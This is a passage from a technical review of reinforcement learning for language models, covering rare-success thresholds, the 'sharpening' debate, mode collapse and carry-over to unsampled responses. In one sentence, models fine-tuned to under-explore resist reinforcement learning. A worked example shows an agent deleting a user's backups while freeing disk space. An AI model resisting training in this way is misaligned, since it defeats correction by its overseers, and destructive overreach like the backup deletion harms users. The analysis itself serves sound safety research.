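In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward stalled at about 0.5 because the policy solved the easy half of the graphs and none of the hard half. To learn the hard graphs, the policy had to solve the easy ones with a method that also worked on the hard ones, but a graph with only two branches can be solved without learning to search ten.

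A policy trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs without training on any of them, so the hard task was evidently within this model's capacity. Before training, the model was too unlikely to produce the right kind of search. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and they leave open how far the result extends to mathematics or programming.

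The researchers had to experiment to find a mixture of difficulties that worked, though including every available difficulty also worked and removed the need to choose. Mixing difficulties depends on the training set containing some related task that the model already sometimes solves.

### Partial credit as a first step

Programming offers another remedy, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept every tape containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

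The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests passed. The policy began to learn, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. Each step produced 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles, so at that rate a fully correct program would appear less than once in 13 steps.

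Sun and colleagues took the policy from this warm-up phase and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 programs, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this jump grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau. The trained policy solved all 100 test puzzles.

The warm-up raised the chance of a full solution from almost zero to a level where the all-or-nothing reward occasionally had one to reinforce. The policy had not yet learned to solve the puzzles, but these occasional successes were enough for it to learn over several hundred more steps.

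The all-or-nothing reward matched what the developers wanted better than partial credit did, since a factory that sorts most robots correctly is still a wrong answer. But partial credit worked better at the start of training because it distinguished between responses that the policy produced. Razin and colleagues' theorem allows for cases like this, where an accurate reward gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

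Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the policy never wrote a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried a sequence of easier puzzles instead of partial credit, and the results were much like those on the graphs. The policy mastered the target family after an intermediate stage on matching patterns, but not after one of similar difficulty on comparing numbers.

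Many tasks have no natural partial credit. Most wrong answers to a math problem earn no credit, and grading the intermediate steps takes a lot of work. A learned reward model could in principle give partial credit. But its grades would still have to guide the policy from its current responses to the one its designers want through improvements that are each common enough for the policy to sample.

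### Counting successful groups

Neither experiment measures how many successes a run needs. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measure this in a small artificial world where they can calculate the base model's chance of success exactly.

Their agents play text puzzles. In one, for example, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie nearby. Normally the key opens the chest four times out of five and the hammer does nothing. In about one game in 20, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. The key's failure looks the same in both cases. After one failure, the chance that the lock has changed is 21%. After two, it is 57%, so the hammer is the better choice.

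Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million such games, played by a scripted player. They varied how often the scripted player switched to the hammer in time, from one in 23 of its decisions after two failures to one in 23,000. The resulting base models switched about as rarely as the scripted player had.

Then they trained the models with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 102,400 attempts per run. Each run covered nine rules, such as the one linking chests to keys and hammers. They counted a run as taking off if, on more than half of the rules, the policy became clearly more likely to switch tools. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the rules, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 fell in between. A run that took off learned the general habit of switching after repeated failure, even on an obstacle where the policy had never tried the right tool.

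A run's chance of taking off rose with its expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. For a run without repeated problems, this number is the sum of 1 − (1 − q)^N over all its groups, where N is the number of attempts per group and q is the base model's chance of switching and winning on that group's problem. Across 400 runs, 35 expected successful groups gave even odds of taking off. With 10, about one run in ten took off, and with 80, about nine in ten did.

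For groups of eight, a threshold of 35 translates into these amounts of training:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with a success | Groups needed for 35 successful ones | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 61 | 490 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 450 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.80% | 4,400 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.080% | 44,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00008% | 44 million | 350 million |

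The last row is the earlier example of a user's factual error that goes uncorrected. That case would require about 1,400 times as many groups as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had prompts. The table applies a threshold from very small models to a different setting, so it indicates the scale of the problem and isn't a forecast.

#### Why groups and not attempts

The number of successful groups predicts the results better than the number of successful attempts. Runs with groups of 256 made the same 102,400 attempts as runs with groups of 4 and found the hammer about as often, but only 1 of 10 took off, compared with 9 of 10 for the small groups. With groups of 256, those attempts covered only 400 problems, and only about 20 of those had a changed lock. A run could therefore have no more than about 20 successful groups, however many attempts succeeded.

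Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' explanation is that one successful attempt is enough to point a group's update toward the hammer, and a second adds little. The formula for the expected push doesn't fully account for this, because it adds up successful attempts regardless of group. The evidence for counting groups comes from their experiments, which varied the learning rate, the optimizer, the form of GRPO and the model's size. In all 13 settings, the number of groups with a success predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts.

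Showing the same problem again creates a new group and a new chance of success. In the runs with 256 attempts per group, all 10 took off when each of the 400 problems appeared eight times. Repetition helped more than the count predicts. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. The count uses only the base model's chance of success, but practice on a problem raises the chance of success on that problem faster than on others.

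#### Larger budgets and runs below the threshold

When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions in the base model's training games, none of 90 runs with the standard budget learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs at the one-in-232 rate four or eight times the standard budget. The count predicted that 15.1 of these runs would learn the switch, and 15 did, so the switch was learnable and the standard run was too short. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the standard budget for an even chance of being learned.

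One long run worked better than several shorter ones with the same total budget. Of 10 long runs, 9 learned the good response. When the budget was split into eight runs that each started from the base model, at least one of the eight learned it in only 3 of 10 cases, because each restart discarded the progress the previous run had made toward its first successes.

Below the threshold, runs that failed to learn the switch lost between a quarter and a half of the small probability that the base model had given it. The key usually works, so training kept reinforcing it at the expense of every alternative, including the best one. The damage seems modest, though. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued such runs with a larger budget, 21 of 30 learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 runs that started from the base model, a difference that could be due to chance.

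The number 35 is specific to this setting. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled it, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million weights, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. The puzzles are also unusually uniform, since one habit solves all nine rules and successes on any of them count toward the same total. In a training set where each problem needs a different idea, each idea would get fewer successes.

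### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a language model any reasoning ability that its base model lacks. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, 0–1% of problems were solved only by the trained model. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training makes the model produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally.

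Several groups replied that the result depends on the task and the length of training. ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, reported that its model learned to solve puzzles on which the base model did poorly. On the factory puzzles used by Sun and colleagues, the model went from no solutions in 128 attempts to nearly perfect scores. They took this as clear evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen abilities the base model already has.

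#### The evidence for sharpening

Later work tested Yue and colleagues' finding on more models, with mixed results. Two researchers named Yang published such tests in autumn 2026.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. The models had 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and all the starting models already reasoned at length before answering. The study divides each model's gain into three parts: finishing more often within the length limit, being right more often when it finishes, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four test sets, after subtracting the problems that the starting model solved but the released model got wrong in all eight attempts.

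Most of the apparent discoveries were problems the starting model could already solve with more attempts. Yang examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in eight attempts. The starting model solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts. For another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when they answered again. In 9, the models differed only in how they wrote the answer, and in 3 there were real differences in the physics. Other researchers found the same pattern in a smaller model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school-level mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got wrong before training and right afterward. Given up to 64 attempts, the model solved all 29 without the training.

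Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examined the claim that base models overtake trained models when both get many attempts. The curves often cross, but the differences are small enough that many crossings could be chance. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, fell behind their base models at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of the four crossings passed the study's statistical test, by a narrow margin, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons.

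The limit on answer length could also change whether a trained model fell behind its base model. One 1.5-billion-weight model never did with a limit of 8,000 tokens. It fell behind at 16,000 tokens, but not by a statistically reliable amount, and fell behind reliably at 32,000. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers and makes the trained model look better.

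Some models fall behind when given many attempts, but the gap is small and not every model shows it. With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-weight models led by 8 and 11 percentage points on a single attempt but trailed by about two points at 128 attempts. Two 7-billion-weight models showed no reliable loss. In Yang's own training runs, four GRPO-trained versions of a small model fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

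#### The evidence for new abilities

Some results on larger models suggest otherwise. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. The starting model and the trained model each got up to 256 attempts at each of 300 problems. Both solved 256 of the problems, only the trained model solved another 33, only the starting model solved 1, and neither solved the remaining 10. The trained model solved more problems with 8 attempts at each than the starting model did with 256.

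*KARL* (2026) describes a similar gain for an agent built on GLM 4.5 Air, the largest model in any of these comparisons. After three rounds of training, the agent did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. The training prompts excluded questions that the base model always or never solved, so the agent must have generalized from the ones in between. However, sixteen attempts are too few to show everything the base model can solve. In Shan Yang's study, many problems that seemed unsolvable after 8 attempts were solved within 64.

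Results also vary with the model that reinforcement learning starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after the usual fine-tuning on examples raised the model's score with one attempt but lowered its score with 32 attempts. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model raised both scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the apparent conflicts between results to differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

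#### What the count adds

Counting successful groups could reconcile much of this evidence. Suppose the base model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In a test with 256 attempts on one such problem, the chance of any success is 2.5%, so the problem would almost always appear unsolvable. A long training run might draw several hundred thousand responses to problems of that type, which could include dozens of successful groups. That would be enough for training to pick up the solution if the threshold is near 35. The trained model would then seem to have an ability that the base model lacked, although training had reinforced only what the policy had sampled.

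The same reasoning explains why many runs show only sharpening. A typical mathematics dataset mixes problems the base model solves fairly often with a few it almost never solves. The easy and moderately difficult problems supply nearly all the successful groups, and therefore nearly all the gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems most in need of new reasoning provide no signal. Sun and colleagues add that training on a large mixed dataset returns to any one hard problem too seldom for a breakthrough to build up.

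The successes can come from an easier problem that teaches the same skill as the hard one. In the graph and puzzle experiments, many problems shared a single method, but physics problems have less in common. Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and reward improved its success rate on a problem only after it had sampled a success on that problem. Giving the model the physical setup as a hint changed it during training, but the study did not show any gain over plain reinforcement learning on new problems without hints.

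The count is therefore most useful for a well-defined skill that many training problems share, and much less useful for a collection of unrelated hard problems. It is also harder to apply to large models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate the probability of a rare action directly because their puzzles allow only a few moves at each step. They tried to extend the work to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, but it made too many invalid moves for them to train it on the games. For free-form answers, the only way to find the chance of a rare success is usually to sample until one appears, so measuring a one-in-ten-million chance takes about as much sampling as finding the response.

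## How training narrows what the policy samples

The more likely the policy is to give a good response, the sooner training can reinforce it, and training keeps changing that likelihood. As a run proceeds, the policy usually concentrates on a few kinds of response, which researchers call mode collapse. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* gives examples such as language models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry, and describes the problem as a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the policy against a reward model learned from people's judgments.

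Some narrowing is intended, since training should eliminate bad responses. But it also eliminates good ones, and the reward model no longer scores a response once the policy stops sampling it.

### Small reward gaps and near-certainty

The average reward is Σ p(y) r(y), so moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one always raises the average. It is highest when all the probability is on the best response, even if the runner-up scores only 0.01 less.

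The size of the reward gap between two responses affects only how long the policy takes to settle on the better one. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, starts at 50% each and follows exact gradients. If p is the probability of the better response and δ is the reward gap, the difference between the two logits grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)δ. The better response reaches 99% after about 54/δ units of training time, which is 108 units for a gap of 0.5 and 5,400 for a gap of 0.01.

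Standard GRPO removes even this delay, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the gap whenever a group contains only two different scores. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0. A difference the designers consider trivial therefore moves the policy as much as one they consider decisive.

### "Wedding" and "party"

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, illustrate the problem with the prompt "We had a" and two possible next words. "Wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. The policy is initially equally likely to choose either word. To keep the arithmetic simple, the baseline starts at zero and then equals the previous reward, and each advantage is added directly to the sampled word's logit.

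| Episode | Word drawn | Reward | Baseline | Advantage | Chance of "wedding" | Chance of "wedding" with their fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | party | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 82% | 62% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| 4 | wedding | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% | 62% |

Each time the sampled word switches between "party" and "wedding", the odds of "wedding" are multiplied by about 1.65, and they have no upper limit. This happens because a "wedding" after a "party" scores above the baseline, which raises the logit for "wedding", while a "party" after a "wedding" scores below it, which lowers the logit for "party". Eight switches after the first episode, the probability of sampling "wedding" is 99.3%.

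Turner and Einhorn add a case in which this may keep the policy from learning a better response. Suppose the designers' preferred response is "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese", which has a reward of 2. The policy can write that only by starting with "party", and training is making "party" rarer, so the reward of 2 may never enter an update.

Their fix, action-conditioned TD error, keeps a separate reward prediction for each word and uses it as the baseline. Once the prediction for a word matches its reward, drawing the word again changes nothing. In the example, each word's logit rises by a total equal to its reward, which leaves "wedding" at 62%. In general, each response's final probability is its starting probability times exp(r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1. The policy still has to draw a word before the fix can credit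 it.

Einhorn tested the idea on a tiny transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards made alternating between cooperating and defecting the best strategy, and PPO learned it immediately. With the fix, the model first alternated with high probability, then drifted toward mixing its moves, and results varied between runs. Turner and Einhorn lean toward thinking it would end up choosing both moves equally often, which they say would be disappointing. PPO's near-certainty was correct here because one strategy was best. They did not compare the methods on a pretrained language model because their models couldn't learn the text adventure they had chosen as a test.

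One commenter objected that the baseline oscillates only because the learning rate is constant, and that the policy collapses because it updates greedily on whatever it has tried so far. Turner replied that the fix converges even with a constant learning rate. The two-response calculation above supports the commenter on the cause, because its baseline is exact and nothing oscillates, yet the policy still approaches certainty.

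The other objection was that designers sometimes want near-certainty. A commenter proposed a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for possibly injuring a coworker. Starting from even odds, the fix would leave the robot risking the injury about once in 24,000 choices. Turner answered that reward shapes how a system makes decisions and doesn't need to reinforce a good decision forever. That may be true of a neural network, but the policy in this example has only two logits, and its risk stays at about one in 24,000.

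Turner says in a footnote that evidence since the first draft made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse in language models, but that the theory still holds under its assumptions. Another forum post is titled *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*. A commenter there, going by impressions from working with samples, thought that OpenAI's original davinci model gave more varied text than its successor 002, and 002 more than 003.

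### Responses that are good enough

Collapse does more damage when the policy settles on a response that is merely acceptable. Shang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with an accurate reward function and exact gradients. They consider one best response, one mediocre response that scores above the policy's starting average, and other responses that score below it. If the best response starts out improbable enough, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre one and stalls there for an arbitrarily long time.

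Their experiments use rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 for the best, mediocre and bad responses. In a calculation with the same rewards, the best response starts at a probability of 0.1%, the mediocre one at 50% and a single bad one at 49.9%. The best response has the largest advantage, but the first push toward the mediocre one is about 400 times stronger because its probability is higher. After about 30 units of training time, the mediocre response is at 99% and the best one has fallen to 0.02%. The best response keeps falling to about 0.0003%, and the policy switches to it only after nearly two million units.

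Giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 instead of 0.8 would raise the best response's probability to 99% in about 370 units of training time. This score is less accurate, but it trains the policy thousands of times faster. Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial. They also prove that, in general, training without the attraction to a mediocre response takes time at most on the order of 1/p, where p is the best response's starting probability. With the attraction, it takes at least on the order of 1/p^(14/13), so the gap grows without limit as p shrinks.

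The theorem assumes that responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses have features in common, training on one also raises the probability of the other, and the stall may not happen. If their features point in opposite directions, the stall lasts longer and the policy may never reach the best response.

Partial credit helped a policy start learning the factory puzzles in the previous section, but it can also keep a policy from learning the harder part of a task. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on prompts with two formatting rules each, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each rule satisfied, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When the model initially followed one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while the all-or-nothing reward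 allowed it to learn both. When it followed the two rules about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit taught both rules and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial credit helps most while full successes are too rare to reinforce, and it hinders learning when the policy can get most of the credit without attempting the rest of the task.

Tasks with many steps can take far longer. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee that exact gradients eventually reach the best policy comes without a time limit, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how long "eventually" can be. They construct a task with at most three actions in each state. The policy begins by choosing among the actions evenly, and training starts equally often from every state, so nothing is hard to reach. The number of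 updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average result is still at least

(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂H))

where S is the number of states, H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The delay builds up along a chain of states. If one state takes N updates to learn, the state two places later takes at least about N^1.5. For example, if the first state needs 1,000 updates, the third needs at least about 32,000, the fifth about 5.6 million and the seventh more than 10 billion. Li and colleagues designed the task to be hard, so the result does not predict how long ordinary training takes. It does show that exact gradients and a well-spread starting point are not enough in general to prevent such delays. The natural policy gradient, which removes the probability weighting, avoids this rapid growth.

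### Equally good responses also disappear

A reward gap isn't necessary for collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two responses changes under exact gradients. The logarithm of p(i)/p(j) moves at the rate

p(i) A(i) − p(j) A(j)

If two responses have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gets the larger push and pulls further ahead.

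Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their own formula requires a qualification. If every response earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratio never moves. Equal rewards lead to collapse only when the policy also writes something worse. Take a problem with two correct solutions, A and B, and one wrong answer:

| Response | Reward | Start | When the wrong answer is down to 1% | When it is down to 0.1% |
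|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 40% | 88% | 96% |
| Solution B | 1 | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 40% | 1% | 0.1% |

Solution B is as good as solution A, but it loses four-fifths of its probability while the policy learns to avoid a mistake. The drift slows as the mistake disappears, because the advantages shrink. Nothing in the objective reverses it.

Random sampling can also narrow a policy, even when the reward favors no response. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study a policy that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for every response and no baseline. The average update is zero, but each batch strengthens whatever the policy happened to draw. They prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, these random steps lower the policy's expected entropy, a measure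 of how widely it spreads its probability. The same holds if every response earns −1. Subtracting the group's average reward would cancel these updates, and in their experiments the standard ways of estimating advantages slowed the loss of entropy.

### Measurements

The best-known early measurement of this narrowing is in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed a model after each stage of training. According to slides by Kirk and Mediratta, the study measured variety in wording, topic and logical content. It measured each both across several responses to one prompt and across responses to different prompts. RLHF produced less varied output than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, but it generalized better to new inputs. The loss of variety was clear for summarization,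 but the study found no meaningful difference for following instructions.

Later work also attributes the narrowing to more than one stage of training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate their theory with a grid that has two goals worth the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to one goal and seven to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early in training, but by the end nearly every attempt went to the goal with more paths. The policy had already found both goals, so a failure to explore can't explain this.

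In one study, researchers fine-tuned a language model on three kinds of puzzle that have many valid answers, such as proposing a causal diagram consistent with some data. They measured what share of the valid answers appeared in samples from the trained model. After GRPO with a KL penalty, the shares were 16%, 32% and 9.5%. Dividing each reward by how often its answer appeared in the group raised the shares to 44%, 90% and 61%.

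Inverse probability scaling can counter this narrowing by giving a rare answer more credit each time it appears. If six of eight attempts reach solution A and two reach solution B, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B, so the two solutions get the same total. At the method's stable point, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. That suits a puzzle whose valid answers are equally good, but if one answer is worth 1 and another 0.8, the policy would still choose the worse one 44% of the time. The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same answer, and it gives no credit to an answer that none of the attempts reached.

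*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurement so far. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, including graph coloring, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs. An automatic checker identifies which solution each correct response gives, so rewording a solution doesn't count as variety. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

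One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, with five runs of each combination. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the model's correct answers became less varied. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the first three difficulty levels, these models got 99% of answers right, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. For the most varied of the small models, with under two billion weights, the figure was 57%, although that model answered only 27% correctly. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions on average, 512 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol turned up between one and four of them. These tests had no untrained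 versions for comparison, so they can't show how much of the narrowness came from reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning can undo such narrowness. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) had four small chat models answer questions from three large opinion surveys, each time in the role of a particular demographic group. For three of the models, two answers typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

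The fourth model started near the human level, but a small amount of training raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey before the ratio came back down. In a second experiment, on programs that people wrote to solve coding problems, two of the models started out more varied than people and two less varied, and training moved all four toward the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between how often two of a model's answers match and how often two people's answers match is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that fits the human data closely enough therefore can't give much less varied answers than people do.

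Supervised fine-tuning takes its examples from people's answers, while on-policy reinforcement learning takes them from the model's own samples. Suppose a third of people give some answer and the model gives it 5% of the time. In supervised fine-tuning, a third of the examples contain that answer and raise its probability. In on-policy training, only 5% of the samples contain it, and that share falls as the answer gets rarer. Mode collapse is therefore avoidable in language models, but on-policy sampling has no outside source of examples to restore answers the model no longer gives.

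### What entropy bonuses and KL penalties preserve

Entropy, the usual measure of spread, is the average of −log p(y) over the policy's responses. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and about 4.6 for one that chooses evenly among 100 responses. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, describe entropy collapse as a rapid fall to near zero during training. They cite a formula fitted to experiments, in which performance equals b − a × exp(entropy). Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. They also cite a proof that the gradient is never larger than twice the entropy, so a policy with zero entropy can't learn.

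A policy's entropy can fall without the policy losing good alternatives. Huang and colleagues split entropy into the spread among correct answers, the spread among wrong answers, and a small term for whether an answer is correct. In their experiments, the wrong answers were usually several times as spread out as the correct ones. If the spread is 2 among correct answers and 10 among wrong ones, raising accuracy from 30% to 90% cuts the total from about 8.2 to 3.1 without removing any correct solutions. Diversity can also fall while entropy stays constant. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators whose policy entropy is fixed in advance by the amount of random noise added at each step, and the pictures grew more and more alike.

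*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term that favors responses that are likely under the base model. The optimal policy under an entropy bonus therefore makes responses with equal rewards equally probable, while the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps them in the proportions they had in the base model. Solutions A and B above would stay at two to one under the KL penalty.

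At its optimum, a KL-penalized policy gives every response a nonzero probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that the policy can't collapse. But that probability can be very small. With β at 0.05 and even starting odds, the optimal policy chooses "party" over "wedding" about once in 22,000 times. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that the KL penalty alone doesn't preserve the base model's variety under common reward structures. The penalty protects alternatives that score almost as well as the best one, and β determines how close they must be.

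An entropy bonus encourages the policy to spread probability across all responses, including nonsense, and there is far more nonsense than good writing. Suppose one good response scores 1, ten billion poor ones score 0, and the bonus has a weight of 0.05. The optimal policy then writes a poor response 95% of the time. Training with a small bonus rarely gets close to that optimum, but Chen and colleagues note that too much entropy makes training unstable. They instead adjust the cap on each update, loosening it for unlikely tokens, because reinforcing those raises entropy, and tightening it for likely ones, because reinforcing those lowers it.

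The KL penalty lowers the reward the policy reaches. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and found that a strong penalty severely limited the gain. With no penalty, accuracy was higher on problems like those in training but collapsed on much harder ones. They propose a narrower penalty that applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. In their runs, it kept about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty and reached higher accuracy.

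In ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared the KL penalty with storing one example of each solution the policy finds and training on all of them equally often. At the same level of variety, the penalty gave lower accuracy on average, though it did better on Python and on a meal-planning task, where the base model was already varied. The penalty can preserve only the variety of the base model, while storage is limited to solutions the policy has found. When the researchers removed an option from a problem after the model had answered, such as one of the colors, models trained with storage were more likely to have another valid answer among their eight attempts.

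### Fewer comparisons for the reward model

The policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all score the same, and such groups become common as training narrows what the policy samples. If the policy writes two kinds of response equally often, a group of eight contains both kinds 99% of the time. Once it writes one kind 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups contain both.

Both recent sets of experiments show signs of this narrowing. Tan and colleagues found that an image generator's samples became less varied during training, and the spread of their rewards shrank. In ModeBench, only groups that mix correct and incorrect answers produce an update, and these were less common in ordinary training than in training with stored solutions.

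Improving the reward model late in a run may change little. Suppose the developers find a flaw in the response the policy samples most often and lower its score from 1 to 0.2. In a group made up entirely of that response, the average also falls to 0.2, so every advantage is still zero and the policy does not change. The correction takes effect only when the group also contains a different response, which earlier training has made rare.

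In the cases so far, narrowing is a side effect of the updates, but it can also be deliberate. Researchers have fine-tuned language models to under-explore, and those models were able to resist reinforcement learning.

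## What carries over to behavior the policy never sampled

Most of the calculations so far gave each response its own logit, so training on one response affected the others only because the probabilities must sum to one. A language model instead computes the probability of every response to every prompt from the same weights, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of responses the policy has never sampled. A policy that learns to correct users' mistakes about history may start correcting their mistakes about medicine, even if no user in training made a medical mistake.

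Good behavior can spread from sampled responses to unsampled ones, and some of the measured effects are large. This is a serious objection to the limit, because if good behavior spreads to all the unsampled responses, the reward model may not need to score them. But the score the reward model would give an unsampled response has no influence on whether that response becomes more or less likely.

### How a sampled response changes an unsampled one

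In the logit equation of Shang and colleagues, carry-over comes from the cross-term, which is added to the effect of a response's own reward. The cross-term sums every other response's probability times its advantage, weighted by the dot product of the two responses' feature vectors. For vectors of length one, the dot product measures similarity and is 1 for identical vectors, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for vectors that point in opposing directions.

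Suppose an agent has to free up space on a disk. The good response deletes the temporary files. The poor response stops to ask a question that the instructions already answer. The destructive response deletes the user's backups without asking. As in the earlier three-response example, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and one in a million, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1.

The good and destructive responses both delete files without hesitating, so let their dot product be 0.8. The destructive response is unlike the poor one, so let that dot product be −0.5. On the first update, the good response contributes 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168 to the push on the destructive response's logit. The poor response contributes −0.21 × −0.5 = 0.105, because an update against hesitation raises the logits of responses that hesitate less. The destructive response's own reward contributes −0.0000017, so the total push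 is upward and about 160,000 times as strong as that downward contribution.

The result depends on the two dot products. In each row below, the destructive response starts at one in a million and training continues until the good response reaches 99%:

| Resemblance to the good response | Resemblance to the poor response | Change in the destructive response's logit | Its final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
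| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 in a million |
| 0.8 | 0 | +1.50 | 0.97 in a million |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | +2.44 | 2.5 in a million |
| 0 | 0.8 | −1.50 | 0.05 in a million |

In the second row, the logit rises but the probability ends slightly below where it began, because the good response's logit rises further. In the third row, training makes deleting backups two and a half times as likely, although the reward model would give it the lowest score of the three. In the last row, the destructive response resembles a response with a negative advantage, and its probability falls almost to zero. Changing the destructive response's reward from −1 to +1 would change each of these final probabilities by less than one part in 1,000.

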